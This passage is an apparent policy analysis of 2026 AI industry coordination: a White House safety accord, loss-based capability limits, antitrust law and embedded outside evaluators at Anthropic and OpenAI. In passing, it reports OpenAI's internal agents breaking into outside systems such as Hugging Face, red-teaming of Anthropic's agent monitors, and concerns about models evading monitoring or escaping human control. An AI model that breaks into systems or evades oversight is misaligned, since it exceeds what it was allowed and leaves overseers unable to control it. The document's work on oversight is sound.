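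1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
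4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them to.

None of the four undertakings limits how fast a company may develop its models. Seventeen days after four of these companies agreed on the need to slow down, they signed promises about supervision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing oneself. Amodei told reporters that the promises were only "a start", a phrase Zuckerberg also used. Sacks, who had demanded a voluntary slowdown, said the companies were "accepting responsibility"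 for safety.

The White House also did not announce any means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment, as under the White House commitments of 2023.

The accord improves on those commitments in one respect. Critics complained in 2023 that nobody had specified who would audit the companies, and the accord now requires each signatory to have an outside assessment and a board committee. But each company chooses its own assessor and has not promised to publish the findings. The board committee could matter most at Meta, whose safety framework gave the board no power over releases, although a committee that only receives reports may still be unable to stop a release. The second layer depends on executives listening. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported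 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

Two state laws could make the promises more binding than the president did. Illinois will require large developers to have a third-party audit from 2028. In California, a developer must follow its published safety framework, so a company that wrote the four layers into its framework could be fined for dropping them. Whether the signatories add the layers to their frameworks would be a good test of how binding they consider the accord.

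The signatures are weak evidence that one company influenced another. Five of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* signed, all on the same day and at the invitation of a president who could harm the business of any of them. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips the others depend on.

### Limits on capability

In November the discussion moved from whether to slow down to how companies would know when to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a record of his company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and suggested using it to set limits for the whole industry. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly it predicts, so a lower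 figure means a better model.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued for such limits on 30 November. They wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, to raise the limit in steps, and to show adequate safeguards before each step. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

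Unlike a pause on a fixed date, a limit on capability makes the leader wait first while the others catch up. The others must also wait once they reach the limit, so the leader can lose its lead without falling behind. That makes the promise easier for a leader to accept, provided that every strong rival is bound by the same limit. A single capable developer outside the agreement could continue past the limit, so the problem of China and of any American company that declines to join remains.

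Someone also has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. If each company judges its own, the limit has the same weakness as OpenAI's existing clause on rivals' conduct, and the company closest to the limit has the strongest reason to judge leniently.

### What the yardstick misses

Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

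First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks such as writing code. Kaplan compared losses with scores on an index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
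| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to build any model with a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could shift its measured loss by changing what it trains on or how it formats the test. Each company also measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not their levels, so a common limit could not simply be one figure.

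The third is that a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be the more dangerous route. Penalizing the wrong thing can make conduct worse, and a company could make this shift while complying fully with the limit.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan also wanted several measurements, covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others. All three are harder to measure than loss, and measuring the speedup in research would require companies to disclose how they work.

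### Antitrust

An agreement among rivals to delay new models could easily violate American antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July statement but warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

Good intentions may not do much to protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A court might view AI differently if the danger were severe and well documented, but a cautious company lawyer would not want to test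 this.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Asking the government for rules carries little risk, because American courts protect the right of competitors to petition jointly, even for restrictions on themselves. That may be one reason the July statement was addressed to Washington. Agreeing on how to test models is also fairly safe, since a shared test withholds nothing from customers. However, companies that exchange detailed plans for future models could face legal trouble. Agreeing on when to release those models carries the most risk.

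Pachocki proposed that companies adopt his limits individually, as the insurers in the UN's climate alliance said they had done with their commitments. But if the companies first negotiated the limits with one another, a court could treat their separate announcements as a single agreement. Trump's signature on the accord did not exempt them from antitrust law, which a president cannot waive by signing a voluntary pledge.

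Congress could solve the problem by authorising coordination or by setting the limits itself, in which case companies would delay models because the law required it, without any agreement between them. In November, Amodei called for a federal law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and set rules on risk assessment, auditing and outside evaluators. He wanted states to remain free to go further, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Johnson called consensus "elusive" and thought technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

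### Whether any company has slowed down

The clearest case is still OpenAI's pause in frontier training, which Altman said the security incident had forced on the company. The pause came before the September endorsements, so they cannot have caused it, and OpenAI was responding to its own failure rather than to a rival's promise. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop temporarily without waiting for an agreement, at least after a serious incident.

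Later signs are ambiguous. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which may shield it from some shareholder pressure. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on the day of the accord it announced products meant to make its AI more capable and independent. Neither the fundraising nor the announcement amounts to slower development, though new products do not prove that research is proceeding at full speed.

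Outsiders would need regular figures from inside the companies to tell whether development was slowing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures in September and wrote that it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development. The figures could therefore serve as a baseline, as long as Anthropic keeps publishing them and other companies start publishing theirs.

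Commercial secrecy limits what independent checks can make public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, even for people who had seen all of it. Rivals trying to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down would have less evidence than METR did.

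## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, so they could judge how fast the company was moving. Two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI, have announced arrangements for embedded evaluators, and no law required either to do so. The practice is new enough that observers can still define in advance what would count as its spreading or stalling.

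Anthropic and OpenAI had both let independent evaluators work inside the company before they promised to do so. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but they could not query the model involved.

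On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same day.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

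| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, for six people | Set separately for each assessor |
| Scope | Risk assessment in general | Chosen questions about alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend) and safeguards |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
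| Payment | METR took none for its first assessment, but used free computing | Transluce takes none, and OpenAI covers its computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may have confidential information removed |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

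METR's first long assessment at Anthropic shows what evaluators can learn from inside access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had told the public that month that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction it could not have made from the public version alone.

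METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions in METR's November assessment were broad, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information. But the work began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so an older agreement may have applied. METR's next report should show whether the new terms make a difference.

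### Less than employee-like

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who get access to a few models and selected internal tests, and it decides whether they get more.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

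The limits on publication may matter more than those on access. Apollo's team cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so Transluce could find warning signs of a similar incident and be unable to tell the public. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

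OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. Its principles for assessors, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), include time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but makes less sense for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge. He noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Altman made his pledge so soon after Amodei's that imitation is the natural explanation for it, but the accord, a common shock, may have shaped what OpenAI did.

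Both companies can be judged against AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and others. It calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, evaluators with no significant commercial ties to the company, several organisations covering different risks, protection from retaliation, and openness about methods and findings. Anthropic comes closer on access and OpenAI on the variety of evaluators. Goodfire is an odd fit among OpenAI's evaluators, though, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought its work looked like contracting, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

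### Where the other seven stand

Google DeepMind and Meta have both let outsiders study internal models, without going as far as Altman or Amodei promised to. They took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In August Google also announced a trial of outside testing in a cryptographically secured environment. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the trial. The environment protects a test from tampering or leaks, but evaluators who only run tests learn little about how a company supervises its own AI agents.

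Hassabis and Musk both expressed general support for embedded evaluators in September, on behalf of Google DeepMind and xAI, but neither stated terms. Google, Meta and xAI also have at least a moral obligation to keep the accord's promise of an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet that promise by hiring an auditor who visits once a year and reads documents.

Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign the accord. The Forum's letter credits statements by five leaders, none of them from these four companies. One of the five is Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which is not in the Index.

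Two companies have acted, two have allowed a lesser form of access, and a fifth has offered support. The other four include all three Chinese developers.

### Bank examiners and their powers

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for the practice, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The American statute on examining national banks, 12 U.S.C. § 481, lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot choose its examiner, negotiate the scope of the examination or end it, and if the examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them.

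Bank examiners generally keep their reports confidential, but they can still influence banks because they have the power to compel changes. METR has no such power, so its influence depends almost entirely on publishing, which the agreements restrict.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to oversee Anthropic effectively. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges observed that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

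METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that METR can be independent. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw everything it has granted. But since the arrangement is ongoing, Anthropic would have to end it openly, and people would ask why. OpenAI's pilots have end dates, so OpenAI could drop a troublesome assessor by not renewing the agreement, which would attract much less attention.

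Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously, report in detail at least quarterly, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. Amodei wants federal law to require embedded evaluators. Illinois's audit requirement is narrower because an auditor can check compliance with a published framework without working alongside staff.

### Knowing whether rivals comply

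Embedded evaluators matter for other commitments because a conditional promise depends on what each company knows about its rivals. Suppose six companies have agreed to hold back, and each will continue only if it thinks the other five are complying. Without inside information, each company gives each rival a 70 per cent chance of complying. Some rivals then admit evaluators who would notice a breach four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If an evaluator reports no breach, the chance that the rival is complying rises from 70 to 92 per cent.

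| Rivals with a clean report | Chance that all five are complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 66% |

Each company that adopts independent evaluators adds more than the one before. If only Anthropic and OpenAI have them, each can check one of its five rivals and is hardly more confident than before. That could support a bargain between the two, but not one that depends on the other four companies.

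Evaluations are also less informative when their scope is narrow. If evaluators can see only half of the relevant work, and therefore detect only two in five breaches, clean reports on all five rivals raise the figure to just 32 per cent. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards and would not reveal whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. METR's assessment of Anthropic came much closer to addressing that question.

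Reports also have to be frequent. If they are quarterly, a company that broke its promise the day after one came out would have three months before the next. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so it would make roughly as much progress in those three months as it made in six months during that period.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that anyone was ready to carry out verification. She argued that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. METR's difficulty in interpreting what it saw inside Anthropic supports her argument.

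Her objection applies to claims that a model is safe. Restraint is easier to check, because companies record whether a training run has stopped and how much computing power it uses. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Outsiders have to trust these reports, but an evaluator with access to training records could check them. Embedded evaluators could therefore verify a slowdown before anyone knows how to certify a model as safe.

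### Whether recruits spread the practice

Amodei's idea is that practices spread when recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. That can't explain Altman's promise, which came too soon after Anthropic's new commitment for any candidate to have rejected OpenAI over it. The same process could still lead OpenAI to improve its terms, or Google DeepMind to adopt the practice next year.

The best evidence would be a rival's recruiting records from before it changed its policy, showing that candidates who turned down its offers had named embedded evaluators as a reason. The order of adoption would also help, because if Amodei is right, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should adopt evaluators first, and practices that applicants never hear about should spread more slowly. He says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, so a study would have to rule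 those out. A candidate who took a lower salary to work where outsiders can inspect would be more convincing than one who only mentioned inspection.

That last test also addresses Mowshowitz's worry that candidates say what Anthropic wants to hear. Suppose 30 out of 100 people who turn down a rival cite embedded evaluators, but 20 of them do so only to fit in. A rival that adopts the practice to win back all 30 will get at most ten and have less reason to keep it, so recruitment could spread a practice that does not last.

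Amodei adds that Anthropic's example influences rivals most when Anthropic is the leading company. This complicates his wider plan, because its example would have less influence if Anthropic slowed down enough to lose its lead.

### Common terms

Companies currently write their own terms for embedded evaluators, so "embedded" can mean almost anything from six weeks at a desk to permanent access. Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July 2026, and three companies were discussing one in September. No such body had settled the terms by mid-November, when OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluators existed.

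The evaluators have moved faster. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets conditions for outside assessments, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. This should make the agreements easier to compare, even if the companies never negotiate common ones.

Developers would probably follow the rules of a body they ran themselves. But that body could set the standard near the level of OpenAI's pilots, because companies that have not yet admitted evaluators would prefer the least intrusive version. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

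### What would count as tipping, and as stalling

A third company adopting independent evaluators would be a modest sign of a tipping point. The sign would be stronger if the company gave its evaluators ongoing access, let them publish unwelcome findings and cited Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangement as a reason for its decision. Adoption by Google DeepMind would be the most informative, because a company with one of the strongest models has more to lose from leaks.

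Tipping also requires that developers lose something by staying out. A large customer might refuse to buy from a developer without embedded evaluators, or researchers might turn down its job offers. If a fourth and fifth company then joined without a new law or another White House ceremony, that would be strong evidence of imitation. Such evidence will be easiest to interpret before 2028, because the Illinois audits will then give companies a shared legal reason to let outsiders in.

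If the other developers still have only annual audits or tests of finished models by the end of 2027, whatever they call them, the practice will have stalled at two companies. It could also shrink without anyone announcing a withdrawal. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not agreed the details. If that assessment does not happen, or covers no more than the pilot, Anthropic will be the only company close to the original promise, although OpenAI will still have a programme called embedded assessment.
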